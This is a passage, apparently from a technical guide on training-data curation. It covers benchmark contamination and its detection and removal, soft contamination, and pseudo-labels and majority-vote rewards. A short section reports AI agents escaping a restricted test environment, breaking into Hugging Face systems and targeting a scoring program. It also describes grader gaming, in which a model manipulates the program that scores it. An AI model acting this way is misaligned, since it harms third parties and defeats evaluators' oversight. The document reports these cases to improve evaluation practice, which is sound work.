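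Keeping some general text limits both the loss of other skills and the concentration of planted pages. If retrieved pages make up 10% of the training data and the rest is a random sample of the crawl, the planted share in the worst case above rises to

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9

times its original value, instead of 100 times. The developer gives up some of the gain on the task in return. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* didn't test such mixtures, only cut-offs at different levels, but its finding that larger models do better with lighter filtering suggests that they would lose less from general text than small ones.

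The last choice is whether to search the open web or a fixed index. Li, Brown and colleagues got better results from Google than from an index of 600 million LAION pictures. When they added the target's category names to the search terms, accuracy on cats and dogs reached 90.8% with Google and 86.7% with LAION. Open search can also find things newer than any index, such as a phone released last month. But the results change from day to day, and anyone who can get a page to rank highly can get it into the training data.

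A developer can audit a fixed index once, publish hashes of its contents and run the same search again later. But the index goes out of date, and it can disappear. By the time Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Pile, its official website and main public host had removed it, so the researchers had to use a copy on their university's computers. For appliance manuals, a developer could build the index from manufacturers' own websites, search the open web only for products missing from it, and have a person check those pages before training.

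## Removing test questions from the training data

Test contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions end up in the training corpus. Selecting pages that resemble the benchmark makes this more likely, but it also happens without such selection because people repost test questions on forums, study sites and code repositories.

### How answers reach a model

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "A cat eats two leaves of a poinsettia plant. Which symptom is the owner most likely to see?" and the correct option is drooling. A model can learn this answer in several ways.

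| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | A quiz site posts the question with its answer |
| Paraphrase | A forum user asks the same thing in other words, and someone gives the answer |
| Translation | A Polish study site has the question in Polish |
| Items of the same kind | The corpus has hundreds of questions about pets that eat plants, all built on the same template |
| Search during the test | The model looks the question up and finds the quiz site |

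*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts the routes of contamination by which remedies fail against them. Keeping a test private would prevent models from training on copies, paraphrases and translations of its questions, because all three derive from the published versions, but it wouldn't stop them from training on similar questions.

A private test can also leak through its source material. If its questions about genetic diseases come from published case reports, those reports are probably already in the crawl. A question that requires the model to predict a discovery becomes a memory test once the training data includes news of that discovery. Comparing the wording of the test with the corpus would reveal neither problem, because the questions themselves haven't been copied.

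### How much a leak raises the score

Suppose a share *c* of the items has leaked and the model gets a share *k* of those right. Its true skill, *s*, is its accuracy on items that haven't leaked. The score is then

*S* = *c* × *k* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

If 10% of the items have leaked, the model gets 95% of those right and its true skill is 60%, the score is

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 63.5%

Solving for the true skill gives

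*s* = (*S* − *c* × *k*) / (1 − *c*) = (0.635 − 0.095) / 0.90 = 60%

To use this formula, a developer has to know both *c* and *k*, and the result depends heavily on *c*. The same score of 63.5% would mean a true skill of 61.8% if 5% of the items had leaked and 50% if 30% had. A developer who knows exactly which items leaked can skip the formula and score the model on the others.

Both methods assume that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If easy questions leak more often, the remaining ones are harder than the test as a whole, and the corrected score will be too low.

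The leak adds *c* × (*k* − *s*) to the score, so weaker models gain more. If the same 10% of questions leak and models answer them correctly 95% of the time, a model with a true skill of 30% gains 6.5 points, while one with a true skill of 90% gains only half a point. Leaks can also change a ranking. The model that scored 63.5% would rank above a model with a true skill of 62% that had not seen any of the questions.

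### Matching word sequences

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for word sequences that a document shares with a test item. Many follow the protocol that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, which is based on sequences of 13 words. A typical search has five steps:

1. Normalise the test items and the documents, for example by removing punctuation and converting different forms of the same character to one.
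2. Build an index of every 13-word sequence in the test items.
3. Go through each document and look up its sequences in the index.
4. Flag a match if the overlap exceeds a threshold, which may be a single shared sequence or a certain share of the item.
5. Remove the document from the corpus before training, or leave the item out when scoring the model.

Removing documents is the better option if the test already exists, since every later user can then run the whole test. Dropping test items works even after training and for tests that came out later, but it makes the test smaller, and scores are comparable only if everyone drops the same items.

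In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a new curation pipeline and how they removed test questions from its output. They used Decon, a matching tool from the Allen Institute for AI, to compare about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks. It flagged 243 documents, which overlapped with 517 test items. MMLU accounted for 117 of the documents and 322 of the items, and HellaSwag for 73 documents and 82 items.

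The inflation formula depends on how much of the test has leaked, but Gowtham and colleagues call this contamination negligible because it affects only about four in a million documents in the corpus. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so 322 different ones would be 2.3% of it. Their largest model scored 32.1% on MMLU. If it had answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly, they would have added about 1.4 points to its score, more than its lead of less than 0.2 points over a model trained on DCLM's data. A small model that sees a question once would probably gain much less, but removing 243 documents takes almost no effort.

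Kim and colleagues checked whether leaked test questions explained the success of their word-matching filter. They indexed the 13-word sequences in the passages, questions and answer options of 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks, then searched for matches in samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items had a match in any sample. The table shows the share of matched items for the other three.

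| Benchmark | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | C4 | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 3.07% | 11.25% | 3.14% | 5.35% |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.64% | 4.91% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| MMLU | 0.64% | 1.39% | 0.37% | 0.58% |

Most of the BoolQ matches probably do no harm. The model gets the passage during the test anyway, and a web page that contains the passage doesn't necessarily contain the answer. For SciQ and MMLU, Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that the overlap raised scores.

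The low figures for the other nine benchmarks are less reassuring than they look, because the sample contained only a million of the 630 million documents in the researchers' version of DCLM. A question that appears in just one document would have about a 1 in 630 chance of being in the sample.

They later searched all 630 million documents and removed about 800,000 (0.13%) that shared at least one sequence with the index. That is more than 300 times the rate in FLUX, but the two searches used different corpora and different matching rules. Kim and colleagues also indexed the benchmarks' practice questions and counted a single shared sequence as a match, while Decon gives each document a similarity score and flags those above a threshold. A contamination rate therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the matching rule.

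Removing the matches hardly changed the scores. Kim and colleagues trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on the cleaned corpus and compared them with the earlier ones on the seven targeted benchmarks. The score fell from 62.4% to 62.2% for the model trained on the filter's selection and rose from 58.3% to 58.8% for the one trained on randomly selected documents. Both changes are within the normal variation between training runs. In a separate check, excluding the matched items from scoring changed the filter's lead by at most 0.05 points.

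### What matching misses

The poinsettia question has 18 words and therefore six sequences of 13 words. All six include the ninth word, "plant". If a quiz site has the same question with "bush" instead, none of the six sequences match, so a search for them will miss that page, as well as the Polish translation.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for leaks of this kind. They define a *semantic duplicate* as a training document that differs from a test item in wording but teaches a model enough to solve it, and call training on such documents *soft contamination*. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses a loop, but the researchers found a function in the training data that does the same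 job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share little wording, but a model that has learned to write either one can solve the task.

The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They computed embeddings for the documents and the test items. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest documents from each of five datasets. A language model judged whether each document was a duplicate of the test item, and a stronger model checked the documents it flagged.

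Every MBPP test item and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, had at least one semantic duplicate. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one, so testing a model only on the problems without duplicates would underestimate its skill.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false positives matter more when counting items with at least one duplicate. When the researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated documents more than 99% of the time. The second judge must have removed many of these mistakes, but probably not all. The CodeForces figure is therefore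 less certain than the MBPP result, which is safe because the judges accepted about 40% of a sample of close matches, far more than errors could explain.

The researchers then tested how many of the confirmed duplicates the standard methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 13-word sequences (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared strings of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
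| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers had reported the model's ZebraLogic score, and the copies were in the data even though they had used a standard procedure to remove test questions. They have since fixed the error. Anyone could find it because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, and the researchers warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

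### What soft contamination does to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on copies or semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. The duplicates were synthetic, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The researchers used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, which is a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, they tried several kinds of duplicate, and the table gives results for the kind that led to the highest score on the trained half.

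| Benchmark | Before | Copies, trained half | Copies, other half | Duplicates, trained half | Duplicates, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on puzzles it had never seen in any form. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied tasks, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves of the benchmark. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to about 28%. Some ZebraLogic items in the half meant to be unseen had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data, so that comparison is less reliable.

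Similarity of subject doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate documents whose embeddings were closest to those of the test items, scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

The researchers call a gain *shallow generalisation* if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gain on MuSR seems to fit this definition, because accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed between 28% and 30%. But random guessing would score about 24% on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The gain on MBPP doesn't fit, since training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

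A second experiment used a number of duplicates meant to be realistic. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given item. They fine-tuned three models separately on 10,000 ordinary examples and on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was higher with the duplicates than without them, by 11.4 points in Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points in Qwen3-8B.

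This number of duplicates is realistic only for a benchmark as common in the corpus as MBPP, whose tasks are everyday exercises in programming courses. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Part of the gap in Olmo 3 also arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that a few hundred disguised test items can raise a score by about ten points, but it doesn't measure how much of any published score comes from them.

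### Measuring the effect of a known leak

Fine-tuning on duplicates may help a model remember answers and may also make it better at the task. To separate these effects, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses a test in which skill can't help. Each of its 2,048 programming tasks needs one missing value, such as a threshold for a database query. The model sees four options and a code name for the task. A private list links each code name to the correct value, and nothing in the task reveals which option is right. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should score 25%.

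For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify a model without changing the original ones. Singh trained each adapter on the values for a different half of the tasks and tested it on all of them. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its value and one from an adapter that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Singh also tested reworded versions of the tasks and versions with renamed tables or data fields.

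| Model and language | Value not seen | Value seen | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The score gains from leaked questions are far too large to be chance variation between tasks. Most of the gain remains when the questions are reworded, so rewriting a leaked question won't necessarily make the test fair again.

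The models still got most of the leaked items wrong, although each adapter had seen every value in its half 64 times. In the inflation formula, *k* would be 28% to 36% here, not 95%, so a developer who assumes that the model knows every leaked item could correct the score by far too much. These values of *k* don't carry over to other models either, because Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, and arbitrary code names are harder to remember than questions that make sense. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

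Other tests ask a model to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. Schaeffer and colleagues studied leaks of such tests in mathematics in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (January 2026). They varied the number of copies of the test in the training data, the stage of training at which the model saw them, the size of the model, the length of the solutions and how randomly the model chose its words. According to Singh, they found that the effect grew with the number of copies, and that memorisation, later training and the way the model generated its answers all interacted. Two developers who find the same number of copies therefore can't assume that their scores are inflated by the same amount.

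### Looking for signs in the model's behaviour

Outsiders can't search the training data of a closed model, so they look in its answers for signs that it was trained on the test questions. They can hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in, or sample many answers to a question and check whether they are suspiciously alike. If they can see the probability the model gives each word, they can look at the least likely words in an item. Unfamiliar text usually has a few words with very low probabilities, and memorised text has fewer.

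Another method uses the order of the questions. If the order in a published test file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. A tester can compare the probability of the published order with those of 99 random shuffles. The published order would rank first by chance in only 1% of tests, which is the method's false alarm rate.

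Such signs can be clear after fine-tuning on a small dataset, where the model sees each item many times. In pretraining, a model may see an item only once among trillions of words. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) cites evidence from 2025 that signs based on the model's outputs may become much less informative at that scale.

A simple calculation shows why. Some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. Suppose that the loss on different texts follows a normal distribution, and that seeing a text lowers the loss on it by *d* standard deviations. If a tester has one seen and one unseen text and picks the one with the lower loss, the chance of picking the seen one is

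Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 76% for *d* = 1, but only 51% for *d* = 0.05. Averaging over thousands of items would make even the smaller shift detectable. But the tester would then need thousands of unseen items that are otherwise just like the test, and any difference in date or style between the two sets could look like a leak.

Post-training can further weaken the signs of contamination, and a negative result doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on test questions. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry in a contamination report is often "unknown".

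Sun and colleagues try to correct a contaminated model's answers without having a clean one for comparison. They train several copies of the model on the same data in different orders. The copies should agree on easy questions, because many training examples support the answer. On hard questions they have memorised, they should be confident but less consistent, since memorisation depends more on when the item appeared. If the model gives the right answer a high probability, *p*, and the standard deviation of that probability across the copies is *σ*, the corrected probability is

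(1 − 2*σ*) × *p*

With *p* = 0.90 and *σ* = 0.20, it falls to 0.54, and the other options share the remaining 0.46 in the same proportions as before.

In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, this method brought the answers closer to those of an uncontaminated model than rewording the questions or shuffling the options did. But the researchers had created the contamination during fine-tuning, where training several copies is affordable. To use it on a leak in pretraining, a developer would have to repeat the whole run several times, which would cost far more than searching the corpus.

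### Answers found during the test

A model with a search tool can find a leaked answer even if its training data was clean. This can happen even on a test published after training ended, so neither removing documents nor writing new questions is enough to prevent it.

The answer may also be in the test environment. Some programming tests ask a model to fix a bug in a real project, and the project's folder may contain its later history, including the fix. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models scored lower once they could no longer see that history.

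Evaluators can delete such files, cut off the network and read the record of what the model did. Angulo and colleagues don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a control, because it works only if the model obeys. They also distinguish finding an answer from *grader gaming*, in which a model manipulates the program that scores it. Isolation helps against finding answers, but grader gaming calls for a better scoring program.

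Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the agents had reached an answer key there, but an independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring program. According to both accounts, the agents had obtained answers by another route in the same runs. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety settings for this test, and Angulo and colleagues caution that one case can't show how often such incidents happen.

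Benchmark creators can't certify that no model will look up the answers, because that depends on the tools and network access in each run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a short record with every score, covering the controls they used and how much time and computing the model had. Two coders examined 41 documents, including developers' reports and evaluation papers, and found that only 13% reported the time and computing allowed and none addressed every route by which answers can leak. The coders often disagreed, with a median kappa of 0.21, so these figures are rough.

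### Remove the questions or change the test?

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing test questions isn't enough to prevent contamination. Word matching misses paraphrases and translations, while a search by meaning either misses many duplicates or deletes a lot of good data. Deleting every semantic duplicate of MBPP, for example, would remove much of what a model needs to learn basic programming. Removed questions can also return later in text written by a contaminated model.

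They see problems with the usual alternatives too. A third party has to run a private test. Developers of closed models won't hand over their parameters, but if they offer access over the internet instead, they receive the questions. Private testing also limits how often people can test, and the cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage. Fresh questions soon end up in new corpora, and changing the questions each year makes scores hard to compare across years. Rewording old questions can make them easier or less useful, and models may already have trained on reworded versions.

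Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model processes a prompt, it computes lists of numbers for each token, called *keys* and *values*, and uses them to generate its answer. The benchmark's creators would run each question through a widely used model and publish these numbers, plus one more list for the last token, in place of the text. A tester would load the numbers into a model, which could continue as if it had processed the question. Ordinary pretraining needs the tokens, so a developer who collected the file by accident couldn't train on it in the usual way.

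Different models use different numbers, so testers would have to translate the numbers from the original model to each new one. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research on connecting parts of different networks as evidence that this is possible, but they haven't built such a benchmark or measured how much translation changes the scores. A model could do badly just because the translation was poor. Nobody could read the questions to check for mistakes. The files would also be large, with 100,000 tokens of questions for Llama-2 7B taking up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with extreme compression. The method also doesn't suit tests of conversations or agents, because later inputs depend on what the model does.

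It is unclear whether the method would stop someone who wanted to cheat. Researchers have recovered text from keys and values in some types of model. The proposal also leaves the answers in plain text, so a developer could probably keep the published numbers fixed and train the model to give the right answer after them. Encrypting the question file would be a much simpler way to guard against accidental leaks, though testers would still have to decrypt it and might then repost the text.

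For now, a developer can combine the simpler remedies. Matching can remove exact copies, and developers should apply it to the post-training data as well as the crawl. A small private test can show whether scores on the public test are inflated. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention one such comparison, in which some models scored up to 13% lower on a private imitation of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics problems. New questions also help if they don't just reuse an old template with different names.

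### When practice is legitimate

A developer should keep a veterinary page that explains why poinsettias make cats drool, even though it contains the answer to a test question. The question tests whether the model knows such facts, and the model is supposed to learn them by reading. Angulo and colleagues count access to information as contamination only if it lets a model achieve its score without relying on the ability the test is meant to measure.

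So whether the training is legitimate depends on what the developer claims. If a developer says that a model can write short Python functions, practising on hundreds of them is ordinary learning, and the gain on HumanEval suggests that the practice carried over. If the developer presents a high MuSR score as evidence of general reasoning, practice on MuSR-style puzzles undermines the claim. Training on exact copies of test items with their answers is hard to justify in either case, since a model can pass by remembering them.

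Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that general ability may not matter if developers can train models on every common task. They accept that such models could be useful, but want developers to say when the test resembles the training data. A model trained on every common task could score well on a benchmark of those tasks and still fail on an unusual one.

Developers can check how far a skill extends by changing names and numbers in the questions, adding irrelevant details or using a related benchmark. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and publishing both results. The model should already score well above chance on the related benchmark, because otherwise an unchanged score will be hard to interpret, as with the detective puzzles.

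A developer building a program to find hazards in appliance manuals should train it on as many descriptions of frayed cables as possible, because customers will submit more of them. The developer should test it on manuals from manufacturers that don't appear in the training data, since companies often reuse safety warnings across products.

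## Making training answers from pages nobody has checked

A developer can find thousands of appliance manuals by searching the crawl, but still has to determine which ones describe a hazard. Pretraining doesn't need labels because the next word on the page serves as the answer. Training a program to sort manuals requires correct labels, and training a model with rewards requires a way to tell which answers are good, but on most subjects the web provides only unverified claims.

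A *pseudo-label* is a training answer that comes from a model, a rule or a vote and that no person has checked. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong. Wrong training labels are called *label noise*, and the harm they do depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern.

### Random errors and patterned ones

Suppose that among manuals with a certain wording, a share *p* really describe a hazard. The best classifier answers "hazard" whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose that each label has the same chance, *e*, of being flipped, whatever the manual. The share labelled "hazard" becomes

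*p*′ = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

which rearranges to

*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½)

As long as *e* is below 50%, *p*′ is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the best classifier stays the same. The flips only make it harder to find, because they multiply the gap between *p* and one half by 1 − 2*e*. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

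Errors that depend on the input can change the best classifier. Suppose a program learns from web pages which of 100 plants are dangerous to cats. The pages are wrong 5% of the time about 90 of the plants, but 70% of the time about the ten that are the subject of popular myths. The overall error rate is only

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70% = 11.5%

A program trained on enough of these pages will get all ten myths wrong, and more pages will only make it more confident, because the errors are not random. If they were, enough pages would overcome them.

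Errors that mostly go in one direction also cause problems. If people who label manuals miss 30% of the hazards and never invent one, *p*′ is 0.7*p*. The program will then output "hazard" only where *p* exceeds 71%, so it will miss many borderline cases.

Most errors on the web probably follow patterns. Typing mistakes are nearly random, but people repeat the poinsettia myth because they read it somewhere, and newspapers print the same scripted article because a government sent it to them.

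### What a vote can fix

Taking the majority answer from several pages is an obvious way to reduce errors. If three pages are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If two of the pages copied the third, there is really only one source, and the figure stays at 80%. A single copy is enough to spoil the vote, because a page and its copy always outvote the third page. If the second and third pages each have a chance *c* of being copies of the first, the majority is right with probability

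0.8 + 0.096(1 − *c*)²

At *c* = 50%, this is 82.4%, so three quarters of the benefit has gone.

Voting makes matters worse if most pages are wrong. Three independent pages that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same problem for votes among a model's own answers. For a question with two possible answers, let *ρ* be the chance that a single vote is right. The chance that *m* independent votes produce a different majority from an unlimited number of votes is at most

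exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²)

With 65 votes and *ρ* = 0.7, the bound is about 0.6%, so the majority is almost certainly right. With *ρ* = 0.3 the bound is the same, but the majority is almost certainly wrong. Adding votes reduces random error but not the error the votes share. Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to tell from the votes alone which case applies, since a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one.

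### Looking for copies

Before counting votes, a developer should group pages that may have the same source. The matching tools used to remove duplicates and test questions will find shared wording. The dates of archived copies and the links between pages may show which page came first.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two websites list the same 100 plants, whose effects on cats are known, and each is wrong about 20 of them. If the sites are independent, both should be right about roughly 64 plants and wrong about only four or so of the same ones (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they share 17 mistakes, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Some plants are easy to get wrong, so a few extra shared mistakes are weak evidence. A shared misspelling or wrong dose is much harder to explain by coincidence.

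Each group then gets one vote, however many pages it has. This will still miss some pages that share a source. A language model can paraphrase an article so thoroughly that none of its wording survives, and two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may publish the same error without seeing each other's pages.

### Search terms and captions as labels

Image researchers were among the first to take labels from the web in bulk. WebVision, a dataset of more than 2.4 million pictures, was built by searching Google Images and Flickr for 1,000 concepts. In datasets of this kind, each picture is labelled with its search term, so the label is correct only if the search engine returned a picture of the intended concept. A search for "crane" can return both birds and building machinery, and the errors recur because everyone who searches for the word gets similar results.

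Gomez, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Web Data for Multimodal Retrieval*, used the text around each picture instead, since a fixed list of terms can't teach a model anything outside the list. They turned captions and hashtags into embeddings and trained an image network to predict the embedding from the picture. One of their datasets had a million Instagram pictures whose captions named one of ten cities. They report that their method was competitive with supervised methods at finding pictures that match a text query. But people don't write captions to serve as training labels, so a caption that mentions London may accompany a photograph of a meal.

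By 2021, some researchers had stopped trusting the search terms. In *Enabling the Network to Surf the Internet*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) downloaded about 3,000 pictures for each of 267 terms, then discarded the terms and shuffled the pictures. Their network learned to recognise when two altered copies came from the same picture, a method *Internet Explorer* later used too. The pseudo-label "these two came from one picture" is always true because both copies are made from the same picture. They then gave the network one or five labelled examples of each of five new categories and compared it with a network pretrained on human labels.

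| Test and examples per category | Human labels | Web pictures, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs, one | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Natural photographs, five | 68.2% | 71.2% |
| Handwritten characters, one | 98.8% | 72.9% |
| Handwritten characters, five | 99.7% | 84.5% |

The web pictures worked as well as labelled ones for photographs but far worse for handwriting, which hardly resembles anything the crawler had collected. So once label noise was removed, distribution shift was the main remaining problem.

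### Letting a model label the pages

In *self-training*, a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. A developer with 300 checked manuals could train a first model on them, run it over 10,000 retrieved manuals and keep the labels it gives with at least 95% confidence. A second model then trains on the checked manuals and the newly labeled data. If many retrieved manuals warn of a "frayed cable" and an "exposed conductor" on the same page, the second model can learn that "exposed conductor" also signals a hazard, though none of the 300 checked manuals contained that phrase.

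This method uses the first program's confidence in a label as a substitute for checking it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older work on classification, which assumed that the boundary between two categories should run through regions with few examples. The assumption fails if the program is confidently wrong. Suppose none of the 300 manuals covered batteries, and the first program is 99% sure that a swollen battery is harmless. The confidence threshold will keep this label while removing doubtful ones, and the second program will see the mistake hundreds of times. Only checked manuals that cover batteries would expose the mistake.

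### Questions and answers written from web documents

A language model can also turn a web page into an exercise. *ARES* (2026) describes a pipeline that first discards pretraining documents with poor text or too little context. For each remaining document, a model writes a question, a reference answer and a *rubric*, which is a weighted list of points for scoring other answers. Another step checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to the document and that nobody could guess the answer from the question's wording.

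These checks can't detect errors in the document itself, because they use it as the standard for a correct answer. From the houseplant article, a model might write "What usually happens to a cat that chews a poinsettia?" with the reference answer "It dies." The pair would pass all three checks because the question is clear, the answer matches the page, and the question's wording doesn't give the answer away. Later training would then reward the model for repeating the myth.

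Suppose 10% of the documents are wrong on the point in question and the model misreads a random 10% of all the documents. About 19% of the answers will then be wrong, ignoring the rare misreading that corrects an error. A perfect faithfulness check removes all the misreadings and leaves an error rate of 10%, which further checking against the same documents cannot reduce.

The pipeline in *The WoW* (2026), which makes questions from educational documents, stores the evidence for each answer and records its source, so a developer can trace every retained statement to a document. If a website later turns out to be unreliable, the developer can delete all the questions that came from it.

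Even published answer keys contain mistakes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that some of the keys in the data for its science and mathematics model were incorrect or inconsistent. One language model solved each question, and another compared the solution with the key. About 80% of the keys matched on the first attempt, and further attempts confirmed another 8%. For each remaining question, a model generated sixteen solutions, and the key was accepted if any of them matched.

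The last rule is lenient. If a solver has a 5% chance of reaching the same wrong answer as the key on each attempt, the chance of at least one match in sixteen is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

On a question with four options, a solver that guessed at random would match a wrong answer key in at least one of its attempts 99% of the time. A match on the first attempt is much stronger evidence that the key is correct, so a developer could give more weight to questions the solver matches on its first attempt.

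Code is easier to check, because a computer can run it. *No Second Run* (2026) collected 260,000 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to software projects, and turned 220,000 of them into tasks with a working environment and tests. Smaller open models then attempted each task in nine set-ups, producing about two million records of attempts. Together with records from other sources, these came to 134 billion tokens for pretraining. The tests serve as the measure of correctness, but the pipeline generated them, so a program that passes may still fail in ways that no test covers.

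Some methods skip the questions. They have the model reason about what comes next in ordinary web text and reward it for predicting the next words correctly. He et al. favour such rewards because they are based on something outside the model and a larger corpus supplies more of them. They say the text provides "latent ground truth", but a false sentence on the page also counts as the right answer, as it does in ordinary pretraining.

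### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Other methods use no outside answers. In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then trained the model on 32 of the attempts, giving a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common answer and 0 to the others. They repeated the vote as the model changed, so the answers treated as correct could improve during training.

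They applied this to a benchmark's questions, without the answers, then tested the model on the same questions. The table shows accuracy before and after. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
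| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics were large, and training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others. On MATH-500, the results came close to those from training on the test questions with their real answers.

Surprisingly, this works even when the majority is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that this happened because the model's wrong answers varied widely. Suppose that 5 of 64 attempts give the right answer, 10 give the same wrong answer and the other 49 give various other wrong answers. The majority answer is wrong, but the 49 correctly get no reward, so 77% of the rewards are right. The remaining errors are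 still harmful, because the model is rewarded only for wrong answers.

This luck depends on having many possible answers. If there are only two, as when the question is whether a manual describes a hazard, a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. With four options, as in GPQA, wrong answers also coincide more often, which may be one reason the gains there were so small. Another is that GPQA requires knowledge, which a model can't acquire by voting.

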